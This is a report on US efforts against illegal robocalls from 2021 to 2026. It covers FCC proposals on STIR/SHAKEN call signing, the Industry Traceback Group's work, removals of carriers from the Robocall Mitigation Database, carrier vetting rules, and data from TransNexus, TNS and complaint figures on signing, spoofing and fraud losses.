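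Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises the FCC's proposal as blocking unsigned calls at all points in the call path, but the FCC would exempt gateway carriers, which may receive lawful unsigned calls from foreign carriers and would keep signing those calls themselves. Calls that arrive over non-IP links would also not be blocked. Every intermediate carrier that received such a call and sent it on by IP would have to sign it, usually with a C-level attestation. This would extend the 2023 rule beyond the first intermediate carrier and replace signatures lost late in the call path.

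The exception for non-IP links would let dishonest carriers avoid signing calls by sending them through old equipment, and the next carrier would have to give those calls a C. The FCC therefore proposed to ban carriers from deliberately choosing a non-IP route when an IP route is available. ACA International, a debt collectors' association, and other groups say that scammers already use non-IP routes to remove signatures. TransNexus reported that the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and attributed at least part of the fall to non-IP routing. A shortage of approved signers is an unlikely explanation, because their number was rising over the same period. Some of the fall may have come from carriers that stopped signing calls for others as the September deadline approached.

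A ban on deliberate non-IP routing would be hard to enforce because of least-cost routing. A carrier may send calls over a non-IP link to hide their source, or simply because that link is the cheapest. The FCC asked how it could prove intent, and whether it should punish the practice regardless of intent. It also asked whether dishonest carriers would respond by giving up their IP links so that no IP route was available.

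The proposed base fine is $1,000 for each call with an improper attestation and for each unsigned call that a carrier should have signed or blocked. At that rate, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have led to a fine of nearly $4 million. A carrier that failed to adopt STIR/SHAKEN at all would face a base fine of $2,500 for a continuing violation, so the per-call fines would matter far more to a company with heavy traffic.

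### Objections and where the proposals stand

Carriers and their associations had raised many of their objections before May 2026, mostly in comments on the caller-name proposal. WISPA, which represents small internet providers, said that ending the exemption for resellers would put them in an "untenable position" because they have no equipment to sign calls. The FCC agreed and proposed to keep that exemption while making resellers choose attestation levels. This may not fully solve the problem, because one way to record a reseller's choice would be to sign with the reseller's own certificate. INCOMPAS, another trade association, had warned in 2023 that many providers might struggle to obtain the company code required for a certificate, though ZipDX told the FCC that resellers could do so.

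Relay services have a stronger case for special treatment. Convo, which connects deaf people who use sign language with hearing people through an interpreter, said its carrier planned to give its users' calls a C attestation, and it feared that other carriers would then block the calls or label them as spam. It also said it could not get permission to sign calls because the STI-GA's conditions did not fit a relay company. Sorenson, another relay company, asked the FCC to require an A attestation for all calls from certified relay services. These services already check who their users are, so an A would often be justified, but the FCC asked whether an automatic A would create a loophole for scammers.

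Some large carriers wanted the FCC to concentrate on offenders. Verizon urged it to direct its "anti-robocall firepower" at companies that abuse call signing. Numeracle argued that carriers cannot be trusted to vet callers even under stricter rules. The FCC's proposal, which falls between these positions, would leave attestation decisions with carriers but limit their discretion and fine them for mistakes.

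The FCC expects the cost to be minimal for carriers that already take their duties seriously. In its analysis, the agency estimates neither the total cost nor the number of illegal calls the measures would stop. It asked commenters how to measure the benefits.

None of these measures was in force by early December 2026. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), released on July 23, still referred to the May measures as proposals, and there was no sign that the agency had adopted them since. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the agency's robocall vote on November 19 was on a separate measure, a ban on direct access to American phone numbers for several Chinese telecom firms. The FCC has proposed to give carriers at least 12 months to comply after publication of any final rules, so the new attestation criteria and the duty to block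 unsigned calls are unlikely to bind anyone before the end of 2027.

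## 2021 to 2026: tracing illegal calls and cutting off carriers

The FCC's latest signing rules are still proposals, but it can already act against carriers that let illegal calls onto the network. An industry group traces suspect calls back to their source, and the FCC can then order other carriers to refuse calls from a company that originated them or would not help with the trace.

### How a traceback works

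The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, traces illegal calls. In July 2020 the FCC made it the single consortium required by the TRACED Act, and nobody else applied for the role in 2024. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), tracing requests come from carriers on the group's steering committee, companies that analyse calls, law enforcement agencies, and organisations that scammers impersonate. The impersonated organisations may have to pay a fee.

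Suppose a YouMail user receives a recorded voicemail in a bank's name and flags it. YouMail sends the recording and the call details to the Traceback Group, whose staff check that the report is credible, that the call looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and that the case is worth the effort. They then notify the recipient's carrier through a secure website. The carrier looks up which company handed it the call and enters that company's name. The group asks that company where it got the call, and continues back along the route until it reaches the originating carrier or a company that cannot or will not answer. The originating carrier can identify its customer, and often warns the customer or closes the account. The group may also pass the case to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or state attorneys general.

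Since January 2024, each carrier has had 24 hours to answer a traceback request. A 2021 rule had required only a timely response. For early tracebacks, investigators needed a separate subpoena for each company on the call's route.

The average traceback in 2024 had 4.9 steps, so it would take about five days if every carrier used its full 24 hours. An intact signature from the originating carrier can shorten the search, because the recipient's carrier can report on the first day who signed the call.

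This shortcut does not always work. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) identified a signing carrier on the call's route in 70% of tracebacks in 2024, and the signer was the originating carrier in 55%. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the group found the originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of tracebacks in 2025. The increase is consistent with the rule that made carriers use their own certificates from September 2025, though the group may not have calculated the two figures in the same way. In about 1,000 tracebacks in 2025, a carrier further along the route had signed the call with an A or a B, although such a carrier would not normally know the caller. Some signers were not on the call's route.

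### What tracebacks have found

The Industry Traceback Group gave the FCC these figures for 2023 and 2024:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Carriers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Carriers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Carriers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
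| Average steps in a traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Completed tracebacks after which the originating carrier warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |
| Subpoenas and similar demands for the group's records | 198 | 330 |

The group traces a few thousand calls a year out of billions and chooses them because they look illegal, so its figures may not be typical of illegal calls as a whole. For example, the recorded growth in live scam calls partly reflects a decision to trace more of them.

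The group did not explain why fewer tracebacks ended with a warning or a closed account, but it described several new obstacles to its investigations. More upstream carriers claimed they could not find the call in their records. Some scammers used look-alike web domains to pose as real carriers, probably to get past other carriers' checks. In about 7% of completed tracebacks in 2024, carriers reported that someone had hacked a customer's phone system or account and used it to place the calls. The group responded by holding a carrier responsible if it had taken calls from an impostor or an uncooperative company.

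Other callers have turned to SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls through them. These calls look like ordinary mobile calls and avoid the checks that a wholesale carrier might apply. The Traceback Group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes as part of an effort to shut them down. Kevin Rupy, a telecommunications lawyer who helped develop the group, told a House subcommittee that SIM boxes cost more to use, which may mean that cheaper routes have become harder to use (*Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, 2026). He added that a SIM box generally needs somebody in the United States to operate it, which gives the police a person to arrest.

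Tracebacks also bear on the dispute about where illegal calls originate. TransNexus reported that about half of tracebacks ended at a foreign carrier in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. This supports the American Bankers Association's view that most illegal calls now enter the network inside the United States. However, the figures rely on carriers' own statements about their location, so a shell company run from abroad would count as American.

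### Notice, correction and removal

The FCC can cut off a carrier's connections by either of two procedures, but appearing in a traceback is not enough by itself.

In one procedure, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau sends a carrier a notice describing suspicious calls, and the carrier must investigate and then either stop the traffic or explain why it was legal. If it does neither, the Bureau issues an initial order that gives it a last chance to comply. If the carrier still does not comply, a final order requires the carriers directly downstream to stop accepting its calls 30 days later. The process can be slow. In April 2024 the FCC sent a notice to Veriwave Telco about recordings that promoted an unknown "National Tax Relief Program". Veriwave did not respond. The FCC issued the initial order on July 8, more than three months after the notice, and had still not ordered other carriers to refuse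 Veriwave's calls.

The other procedure concerns the carrier's filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which other carriers must check before they accept its traffic. If the filing is defective, the FCC tells the carrier what is wrong and orders it to fix the filing or show why it should stay in the database. If the carrier fails to do either, the FCC removes it, and all other carriers have two days to begin blocking its calls. The FCC can remove a carrier for a defective filing alone, without proving that it handled any illegal calls.

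The FCC first moved to remove carriers from the database in 2022, when it started proceedings against seven of them. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said in a statement that fines weren't enough on their own, according to CyberScoop's *'Fines alone aren't enough'*. The carriers had 14 days to respond, according to *FCC Enforcement Bureau Orders 7 Providers to Show Cause*. Later that year, one of the seven, Global UC, became the first carrier to be removed.

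These early cases involved few companies. In *FCC Prohibits Call Traffic from Providers*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argued that action against a small number of carriers with missing paperwork would not meaningfully reduce the billions of illegal calls. EPIC wanted the FCC to pursue carriers that were transmitting the calls or repeatedly ignoring tracebacks.

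The FCC greatly expanded its use of removal in December 2024, when it ordered 2,411 carriers to correct their filings or explain why they should not be removed. On August 6, 2025, it removed 185 carriers, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback as the originating carrier, the gateway carrier or a company that did not respond. Later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. A removed carrier needs express approval from two FCC bureaus to file again.

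Later removals have been much smaller. The FCC cut off 14 carriers on September 2, 2026, for failing to correct their filings (FCC, 2026). In October it ordered carriers to block Digital Solutions, which had not dealt with suspected illegal calls or corrected its certification (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). It also banned Mexico IP Phone for using deceptive methods (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*). On November 13 it removed eight carriers for ignoring several traceback requests, the kind of case EPIC had wanted it to bring. That brought the total since January 2025 to more than 1,400 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Nearly all of those removals were therefore in August 2025.

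### How much removal hurts

The argument for removing carriers from the network is that they can often avoid paying fines but cannot do business without access. Bercu (2025), who heads the Traceback Group, told Congress that the FCC's power to cut carriers off "gives real teeth to the regime".

The operators of the car-warranty campaign placed more than five billion calls in three months of 2021. When the FCC directed all American carriers to act against the traffic, the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours, according to FCC findings that Rupy cited. Such a large fall in one day is hard to attribute to anything other than the order. The order targeted one campaign and did not remove a carrier from the database, but it similarly closed the callers' routes. The FCC later fined the operators nearly $300 million, but it had collected none of the money by the end of 2024.

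Fines may still deter some callers. Rupy also credited an FCC case about holiday and timeshare calls with halving such calls in 2017. But a drop found by a simple before-and-after comparison like this one could more easily have other causes, such as callers moving on to a different scam.

The main weakness of removal is that the people behind a carrier can start another one. ACA International told the FCC that punished companies keep "simply reappearing as new companies". The Traceback Group has found sets of carriers that seem to be the same business under different names. In 2025 its tracebacks identified an average of at least 30 new carriers a month. Some database filings used the stolen identities of real companies. The FCC was also looking into whether people create dummy filings so that a new company can start sending illegal calls quickly.

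Removal therefore hurts a carrier most when its business is hard to move to a new company. A rural phone company would lose its customers and much of the value of its network, while a firm with rented servers, online sign-up and a virtual office may lose little more than its name. Requiring removed carriers to get approval before filing again helps only if the FCC recognises when the same people are running a new company.

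The number of removals is also a poor measure of how many illegal calls the FCC stopped. The FCC linked the first 185 carriers removed in August 2025 to tracebacks, but it removed the other 1,200 or so because of their filings. Some of those may have originated no illegal calls, or no calls at all. Only a few of the 2,411 carriers in the proceeding lost permission to sign calls, probably because most had never had it. No more than about 1,500 carriers nationwide had permission at the end of 2024.

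Which carriers the FCC removes matters more than how many, because illegal traffic appears to be highly concentrated. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers, about 0.2% of those in the database, accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 accounted for 90%. ZipDX's sample may not be representative, and the worst carriers probably change from year to year as old names disappear. But if the figures are roughly right, the FCC could remove a thousand minor carriers without greatly reducing the number of illegal calls.

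The concentration also means that other carriers should be able to recognise the worst offenders. The National Consumer Law Center gave the FCC the example of SK Teleco. Downstream carriers had learned of its role in scam robocalls from many tracebacks, yet they continued to pass on its calls.

### Revoking permission to sign

The STI-GA could also exclude such carriers by revoking their permission to sign calls. It has done this to some carriers after the FCC acted against them, but rarely on its own initiative except over fees and paperwork. Carriers can appeal a revocation to the FCC, but none had done so by May 2026. Some probably would have if the STI-GA had often punished carriers for improper signing.

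Revocation also depends on other carriers checking for it. The Traceback Group found that a few carriers kept signing calls after losing their certificates. Those signatures should fail when a receiving carrier checks the list of revoked certificates, but a carrier that skips this step may accept them.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to make the STI-GA investigate applicants before letting them sign calls. At present, an applicant needs the right registrations, but nobody has to verify that it is a legitimate business. The STI-GA would also have to obtain information from the Traceback Group and from companies that analyse calls, consider evidence even without a formal complaint, and report to the FCC every quarter. The FCC asked whether ten business days would be an appropriate deadline for acting on evidence of wrongdoing, since a carrier can send a great many calls in that time.

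The proposal also covers certification authorities. FCC staff had heard anecdotal reports that some of them issue a disproportionate share of the certificates that carriers use for improper attestations, and the FCC asked for more evidence. As far as the FCC knew, the STI-GA had never suspended or removed a certification authority. The STI-GA also had no conflict-of-interest policy for an authority that issues certificates to a carrier with the same owner.

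### The duty to know customers and upstream carriers

Tracebacks and removals happen after people have received the calls. Two other rules require carriers to keep illegal callers off the network. Under the know-your-customer rule, an originating carrier must take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. Under the know-your-upstream rule, every carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that its direct upstream carriers are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The upstream rule already applied to gateway carriers when the FCC extended it to all carriers in 2023.

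When the clinic opens an account, its carrier must therefore check that the clinic is a genuine customer and will not place illegal calls. The next carrier on the route does not have to investigate the clinic, but it has to know the clinic's carrier. If each carrier checks the one before it, every company on the route is monitored by another.

The FCC let carriers decide which checks to make. In May 2024, it publicly identified a network of companies and managers, which it calls Royal Tiger, so that carriers could look for the same names among their applicants. The network had members in the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and India, and had repeatedly transmitted calls that impersonated government bodies, banks and utilities. The FCC concluded that letting carriers choose their own checks had allowed some to skip even basic ones.

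### The 2026 proposals on vetting

In April 2026 the FCC proposed to specify what the know-your-customer duty involves. It asked for comment on what information originating carriers should collect from new and renewing customers, how to verify it, how long to keep it and when to check it again.

The May proposal on upstream carriers is more detailed. The FCC proposed to drop the words "high volume" from the existing duty, so that carriers would have to take effective measures against all illegal calls from upstream. The proposed checks have five parts:

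| Part | Examples of what a carrier would have to do |
|---|---|
| Collect information | Obtain the upstream carrier's legal name, real business address, bank details, and the names of everyone who owns 10% or more |
| Review compliance | Check its database filing, its permission to sign calls and any FCC action against it |
| Verify | Speak to an owner or manager, and look for signs of a shell company, such as a copied website or AI-generated staff photos |
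| Monitor | Analyse its calls for suspicious patterns and follow up new evidence |
| Respond | Refuse or end service if there are reasonable grounds to think that it is not genuine or is likely to transmit illegal calls |

Some of these checks are meant to catch companies that return under new names. A carrier would check whether each applicant shares an address, web domain or staff with any of the carrier's own current or former upstream carriers. It would also ask whether another carrier had refused the applicant service. It would have to make the checks before signing or renewing a contract and, for most existing upstream carriers, within six months of the rules taking effect.

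The FCC would require five business days' notice before a carrier ends service, and asked whether 30 days was a suitable limit for investigating evidence and acting on it. ZipDX suggested that the FCC consider a 72-hour limit when an upstream carrier does not resolve a problem. Thirty days would give an honest company time to explain an odd pattern of calls, but a robocaller could place millions of calls in that time.

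#### Privacy and cost

The proposal would require carriers to share a lot of personal information. They would collect copies of owners' and managers' government identification, along with their citizenship and country of residence, and keep the records for at least four years. A carrier that sends calls through ten wholesalers would have to give these records to all ten. A leak could help scammers who pose as real carriers. The FCC acknowledged that its rules could create new risks and asked what safeguards it should require.

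The FCC expects carriers that have done very little so far to bear the greatest cost, and it considers this justified. It asked whether small carriers would have particular difficulty. Carriers could hire another company to do the checks but would remain responsible for them.

A carrier might also use the checks as a pretext for refusing to serve a competitor. To limit this risk, the FCC would require an "objectively reasonable" basis for each refusal and protect carriers from liability if they had one.

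Speaking about Congress and regulators generally, Rupy also argued against detailed rules. He said fraudsters change their methods quickly, so fixed requirements burden honest companies and soon become outdated. His example was a task force on SIM boxes, formed by the Traceback Group and large mobile carriers, whose work a checklist would not have anticipated. This is a good reason to let carriers go beyond the listed checks, as the FCC's proposal would. The argument is weaker against setting any minimum, because carriers were already under a flexible duty when they kept taking calls from companies like SK Teleco.

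### Tightening the database

The FCC has also made it harder to keep an inaccurate filing in the database. Under rules adopted in December 2024 and in force since February 2026, carriers must confirm their filings and pay a fee every year, and must correct the information within ten business days of a change. Along with these rules, the FCC adopted higher base fines for false information and plans for a more secure login and a way to report bad filings. Annual confirmation should expose companies that have closed or lost interest, but scammers can still easily confirm false filings.

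The database kept growing despite the removals and had passed 11,000 filings by July 2026, when the FCC proposed further changes. The proposals cover who must file, what they must provide, how to identify and remove bad carriers, how to keep removed carriers out, and audits. The most important change, which Rupy described as part of the plan, would be to vet companies before they enter the database.

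State attorneys general are interested in the database because they use it in their own work. In November 2026, 49 of them sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening it, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

They have also pressured carriers directly. In August 2025, a task force of attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 smaller carriers. It later reported that the FCC had removed 13 companies from the database, that 19 no longer appeared in tracebacks, and that at least four carriers had closed high-risk customers' accounts. These results are encouraging, but the letters may not have caused all of them, because the FCC was carrying out its mass removals at the same time. A company may also stop appearing in tracebacks because it has changed its name.

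The task force then wrote to four larger companies, Lumen, Peerless, Bandwidth and Inteliquent, telling them to stop routing millions of suspected illegal robocalls, according to Mondaq's *AGs Call Out Major Providers in Ongoing Robocall Crackdown*. Small carriers often depend on large ones to reach the rest of the network, so one large carrier that refuses bad traffic can affect many small ones. A large carrier also has valuable business to protect and cannot simply reopen under another name. Bandwidth had been among the first carriers to exchange signed calls, but besides signing its own customers' calls, it still had to decide which other carriers to do business with.

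### Access to phone numbers

Scammers do not need to spoof a number if they can rent one. In 2025 only about 75 tracebacks involved a spoofed number with an A attestation, according to TransNexus. A caller who rents numbers can also switch to a new one when people start blocking the old one. The FCC has therefore tried to limit who can obtain numbers.

Carriers get numbers either directly from the national numbering administrator or from another carrier. Internet-phone companies need FCC authorisation for direct access. In December 2025 the FCC decided that all companies with this authorisation must make the same certifications, ending the different rules for older holders. The change took effect on March 19, 2026 (FCC, 2026), and affected companies had 30 days to file the new certifications or risk losing their authorisation.

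The FCC also sought comment on how to take numbers back from companies that lose their authorisation, and whether to restrict access for companies on its list of national security risks, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers* (2025). Taking numbers back is difficult because some may already belong to ordinary customers, who would lose them through no fault of their own.

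On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The FCC presented the ban as a measure against both robocalls and Chinese espionage. The ban will probably do little to reduce robocalls, because fewer than 10% of tracebacks in 2025 ended at any foreign carrier. A company without direct access can also generally get numbers from another carrier, unless the FCC prohibits that too.

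## 2021 to 2026: what the data show about signing, spoofing and robocalls

Congress required carriers to sign calls, hoping to reduce fraudulent calls, but signing, spoofing and robocalls can each change without the others. If robocallers switch from spoofed numbers to rented ones, carriers can sign every call correctly and people will still receive as many illegal calls as before. The available figures suggest that something like this has happened. They need careful interpretation because no single organisation measures signing, spoofing and robocalls, and several organisations that publish figures also sell related products.

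### How many calls arrive with a signature

TransNexus has published monthly figures on signed calls since April 2021. The figures cover calls that hundreds of carriers using its signing and screening software receive from other companies. TransNexus has asked the FCC to require carriers with non-IP links to either replace them or adopt an authentication method for them. A low share of signed calls supports that request, and the requirement could bring the company more customers.

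Wang and colleagues reported that in the first years of the mandate, carriers signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet-phone calls, but only 15–24% of the calls reaching terminating networks had valid signatures. They attributed many of the lost signatures to non-IP links. The gap between the two figures may overstate the losses somewhat, because the lower figure could include calls that began on non-IP networks and never had a signature.

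By October 2024 TransNexus put the share of calls arriving signed at 49.3%. The share then fell for most of a year before recovering, according to the company's reports for July 2025, October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, and its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026):

| Month | Calls arriving with a signature |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49.3% |
| July 2025 | 38.2% |
| October 2025 | 38.8% |
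| December 2025 | 44.4% |
| February 2026 | 44.5% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% |

The August 2026 figure is the highest TransNexus has recorded.

The share of calls that arrived signed fell in mid-2025 even though more carriers were signing calls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (2025) counted 1,185 carriers whose signed calls reached its customers. By October there were 1,472, an increase of 24%, but the share of calls arriving signed had fallen from 40.4% to 38.8%. TransNexus blamed non-IP routing. Another reason may be that many of the new signers were small, since a company that places few calls adds one to the count of signers but barely changes the share of calls that are signed.

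The recovery is harder to explain. More carriers may have moved to IP links, or companies that had relied on others to sign their calls may have taken some months to start signing for themselves. TransNexus' sample may also have changed. The company described it as "well over a hundred" carriers until January 2026 and as "hundreds" from February. The share barely changed between those two months, but carriers that joined later could have raised it.

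The signatures on some of the newly signed calls may also be of little use to the carriers that receive them. In August 2026, 33.8% of all calls arrived with an A attestation, 5.7% with a B and 8.0% with a C. Another 7.3% were signed but had no reported attestation level, up from 2.3% in October 2025. If the additional calls in this last group had faulty or incomplete tokens, the real improvement was about 11 percentage points instead of 16.

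### Why another company reports 85%

Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2026) reports that 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest carriers had a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% of the traffic between smaller carriers. The seven were AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon.

TNS analyses more than 1.5 billion call events a day for over 500 operators, and at one point four of the seven large carriers were its customers. A month before publishing the 2025 figures, it launched a service that moves smaller carriers from non-IP to IP equipment. It therefore has a commercial reason to present large carriers as successful and small ones as needing help, but the gap it reports is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

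The two companies' figures differ mainly because they count different calls. TNS's 85% figure covers only calls between seven companies that have largely modern networks and can often connect to each other directly. TransNexus counts whatever its customers receive from other companies, including calls from small carriers and calls that have passed through several intermediate carriers. Its result falls between TNS's two figures, as expected for a mixed sample. Neither company has a random sample of American calls, so the national share remains uncertain.

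Smalley's *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules* cites a later TNS report that gave 85% for large carriers and 20% for smaller ones. These figures do not establish Smalley's claim that most smaller carriers were not complying with the TRACED Act, because the law gives non-IP networks an extension, and a call that arrives unsigned may have lost its signature on another company's equipment.

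The signed share of traffic between the large carriers seems to have plateaued early, at 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024) and 86% in 2024 (TNS, 2025). Any large improvement since then must have come from calls that involve other companies.

### What an A attestation tells the recipient

TransNexus also uses its software to identify robocalls among the calls its customers receive. It does not separate legal robocalls from illegal ones. Its August 2026 percentages imply the following for every 10,000 calls:

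| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls among them | Share that are robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |

A call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A, so the levels do help identify robocalls. But so many calls receive an A that they still accounted for about 39% of the robocalls in the table. About one in 63 calls with an A was a robocall, half the overall rate of about one in 31 (3.2%).

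If the 3.2% covers unsigned calls as well as signed ones, calls with no reported attestation level had a robocall rate of about 3.5%. A call with a C attestation would then be more likely than an unsigned one to be a robocall. This is plausible because carriers give a C to calls whose source they do not know, while many unsigned calls are ordinary calls that passed through old equipment.

These rates can change quickly. Wang and colleagues reported that around 2022 robocalls made up about a quarter of calls with a B and a third of those with a C. The rate among calls with a B fell by 14.4 percentage points in December 2025, after rising sharply in October and November. Relatively few calls receive a B, so a few busy robocallers changing carriers could cause swings this large.

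#### The carriers that sign the most robocalls

TransNexus publishes separate figures for the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls. In August 2026, 71% of the calls these companies signed had an A attestation and 27% had a C. Robocalls made up 69% of the calls with a C.

The drop in the share with an A, from 90.3% in October 2025 to 71%, probably does not show a trend of improvement. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) put the share at 27.2%, because most of the group's calls had a B that month, and by December it was back to 88.1%. The ten companies can also change from month to month. They are ranked by the proportion of their calls that are robocalls, so a company that signs few calls can rank above a large carrier with many more robocalls.

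An A-level attestation from one of these companies is almost useless to the person receiving the call. The signer's identity is more informative than the level it chose. ZipDX made this argument to the FCC in 2025 and proposed that terminating carriers judge a call partly by how its signer's earlier calls had turned out, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. Carriers can do this even when the attestation is false, because the signature still identifies the signer.

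Other evidence concerns calls that were definitely or probably illegal. The American Bankers Association and other groups analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B, according to the FCC. The result is hard to interpret because the groups gave one figure for both levels. A carrier that gives a B does not vouch for the number, so the B's may have been correct. Numeracle, which sells services for verifying callers, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A. Many of those A's may also have been correct, because a caller can make illegal calls from a number it has the right to use.

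### Whether spoofing fell

Nobody counts spoofed calls directly. A terminating carrier that receives an unsigned call usually cannot tell whether the caller has a right to the number, which is the problem that signing was meant to solve. The best long-running evidence is the number of complaints people make to the FCC:

| Year | Illegal spoofing | Robocalls and junk faxes | Do Not Call violations |
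|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about spoofing fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, while complaints about robocalls and faxes fell by 28% and those about Do Not Call violations by 25%. This difference suggests that people had not merely grown tired of complaining, which should have reduced all three categories by similar amounts. The difference is clearest in 2024, when Do Not Call complaints rose by 26% and robocall complaints by 7%, but spoofing complaints fell by another 8%.

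Complaints are still a rough guide to spoofing. People cannot see whether a caller's number is false, and may find out only by calling back. Other complaints may come from people who get return calls from strangers because scammers displayed their numbers. The FCC also counts one complaint under several headings if it alleges several violations. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* gives a total of 906,622 complaints over the five years, but that figure adds all the columns together, including a fourth for technical violations, so it counts some complaints two or three times.

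Tracebacks support this, though they are not a random sample. According to TransNexus, only about 75 tracebacks in 2025 involved a spoofed number with an A, and about 45 of those came from a hacked calling platform. The bankers' study of 12,900 calls does not contradict this, because it collected only spoofed calls and so could show how carriers signed them but not how common they were.

#### From spoofed numbers to rented ones

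A robocaller who spoofs can display a different number on every call. The number often has the recipient's area code, because people are more likely to answer a local number. Blocking and signing made this tactic less reliable.

Rented numbers can be local too, and a carrier can give calls from them an A without breaking any rule. When screening software starts to block the numbers, the caller can replace them. The Congressional Research Service gives this tactic as an example of how robocallers get around countermeasures. When the FCC (2025) announced its December 2025 rules on access to numbers, it said bad actors had used internet-phone companies with such access to "bypass" signing and tracebacks.

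The change has some benefits for the public. A scammer with a rented number cannot make a bank's real number appear on the screen, and innocent people receive fewer angry calls about scams. Renting also creates an account and a payment that investigators can trace, though these may lead only to a shell company. But a fraudulent call from a rented number is just as dangerous to the person who answers if the caller is persuasive.

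### Whether illegal robocalls fell

#### Call volumes

The call-protection company YouMail estimated that Americans received a record 5.5 billion robocalls in October 2022, as Wang and colleagues noted. It estimated 4.1 billion in December 2025, 4.2 billion in April 2026 and about 4.35 billion in July, which is about a fifth below the record. Single months are a poor basis for comparison, though, because a few large campaigns can move the total.

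Altwlkany and colleagues cite figures from the PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, showing that telemarketing and scam calls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the highest monthly average since 2019. They also report that these calls rose by 15.6% that year. The 2.56 billion is well below YouMail's monthly totals, probably because it leaves out reminders and other calls that people want. If so, the calls that the rules were meant to reduce have increased, while the overall total has stayed below its 2022 record.

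#### Complaints to the FTC

The FTC receives far more complaints than the FCC. It received 2.12 million about unwanted calls in 2023, 2.09 million in 2024 and more than 2.6 million in 2025. Of these, 54.6%, 52.7% and 61.2% were about robocalls, or about 1.16 million, 1.10 million and 1.59 million complaints. Robocall complaints rose by roughly 45% in 2025, three times as fast as the number of scam and telemarketing calls. Robocalls may have become more objectionable, or more people may have decided to report them.

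Even after that rise, the FTC received fewer than half as many robocall complaints as in 2016. The agency credits the long decline to its own enforcement, including cases against internet-phone companies and suppliers of dialling software (Orrick, 2026), though it has an obvious interest in that explanation. Nearly 90% of people no longer answer calls from unknown numbers, according to a YouGov survey cited by Wang and colleagues, and people have less reason to report calls that they ignore or their phones silence.

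#### Losses

The median loss to phone fraud reported to the FTC rose from $1,400 in 2022 to $1,835 in 2025, an increase of 31%, which was well above inflation. The median doesn't show whether more people became victims. The reports cover both live and recorded calls, and a large robocall campaign may show up less in them than a small group of skilled fraudsters who call people individually.

Estimates of total losses depend heavily on the method. The FTC's 2025 figure, based on losses people reported, was $1.1 billion. A 2022 survey cited by Wang and colleagues estimated that phone scams took nearly $40 billion in a year. Unreported losses explain some of the difference, but surveys can also exaggerate. Researchers scale the answers up to the whole country, so a few respondents who misremember a large sum can greatly inflate the estimate.

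Some fraud has moved from phone calls to other channels. By 2025, text and email had each overtaken calls as a method of contact in the FTC's fraud reports, and calls accounted for 17% of reports. Impostors most often made contact by text that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. STIR/SHAKEN does not cover texts, and the FCC has declined to require authentication for them because it considered the technology too immature. A fall in illegal calls could therefore overstate the benefit to the public if the same people receive fraudulent texts instead.

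### Measurements from unused phone lines

The number of complaints depends on people's willingness to report calls. Researchers can avoid this problem with a honeypot, a set of phone numbers that belong to nobody and exist only to attract unwanted calls. Since no one gives these numbers to a clinic or a school, almost any call to them is unsolicited or a mistake.

Altwlkany and colleagues set up a honeypot of more than 100,000 numbers and collected data from 65 countries over nine months. They recorded 8.7 million calls, an average of at most about ten a month per number. They also published 677 recordings and 839 transcripts in English, Spanish, Chinese and Polish, which they sorted into 28 robocall campaigns. At least one person checked each recording and transcript.

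Researchers found that people in many countries receive robocalls, but that the problem is much worse in the United States than anywhere else. They also write that STIR/SHAKEN has "frankly, not been effective". To explain why, they cite follow-up work by the team behind an earlier American study, which found that the system cannot fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that pass through old equipment, and that robocallers have adapted to these limits.

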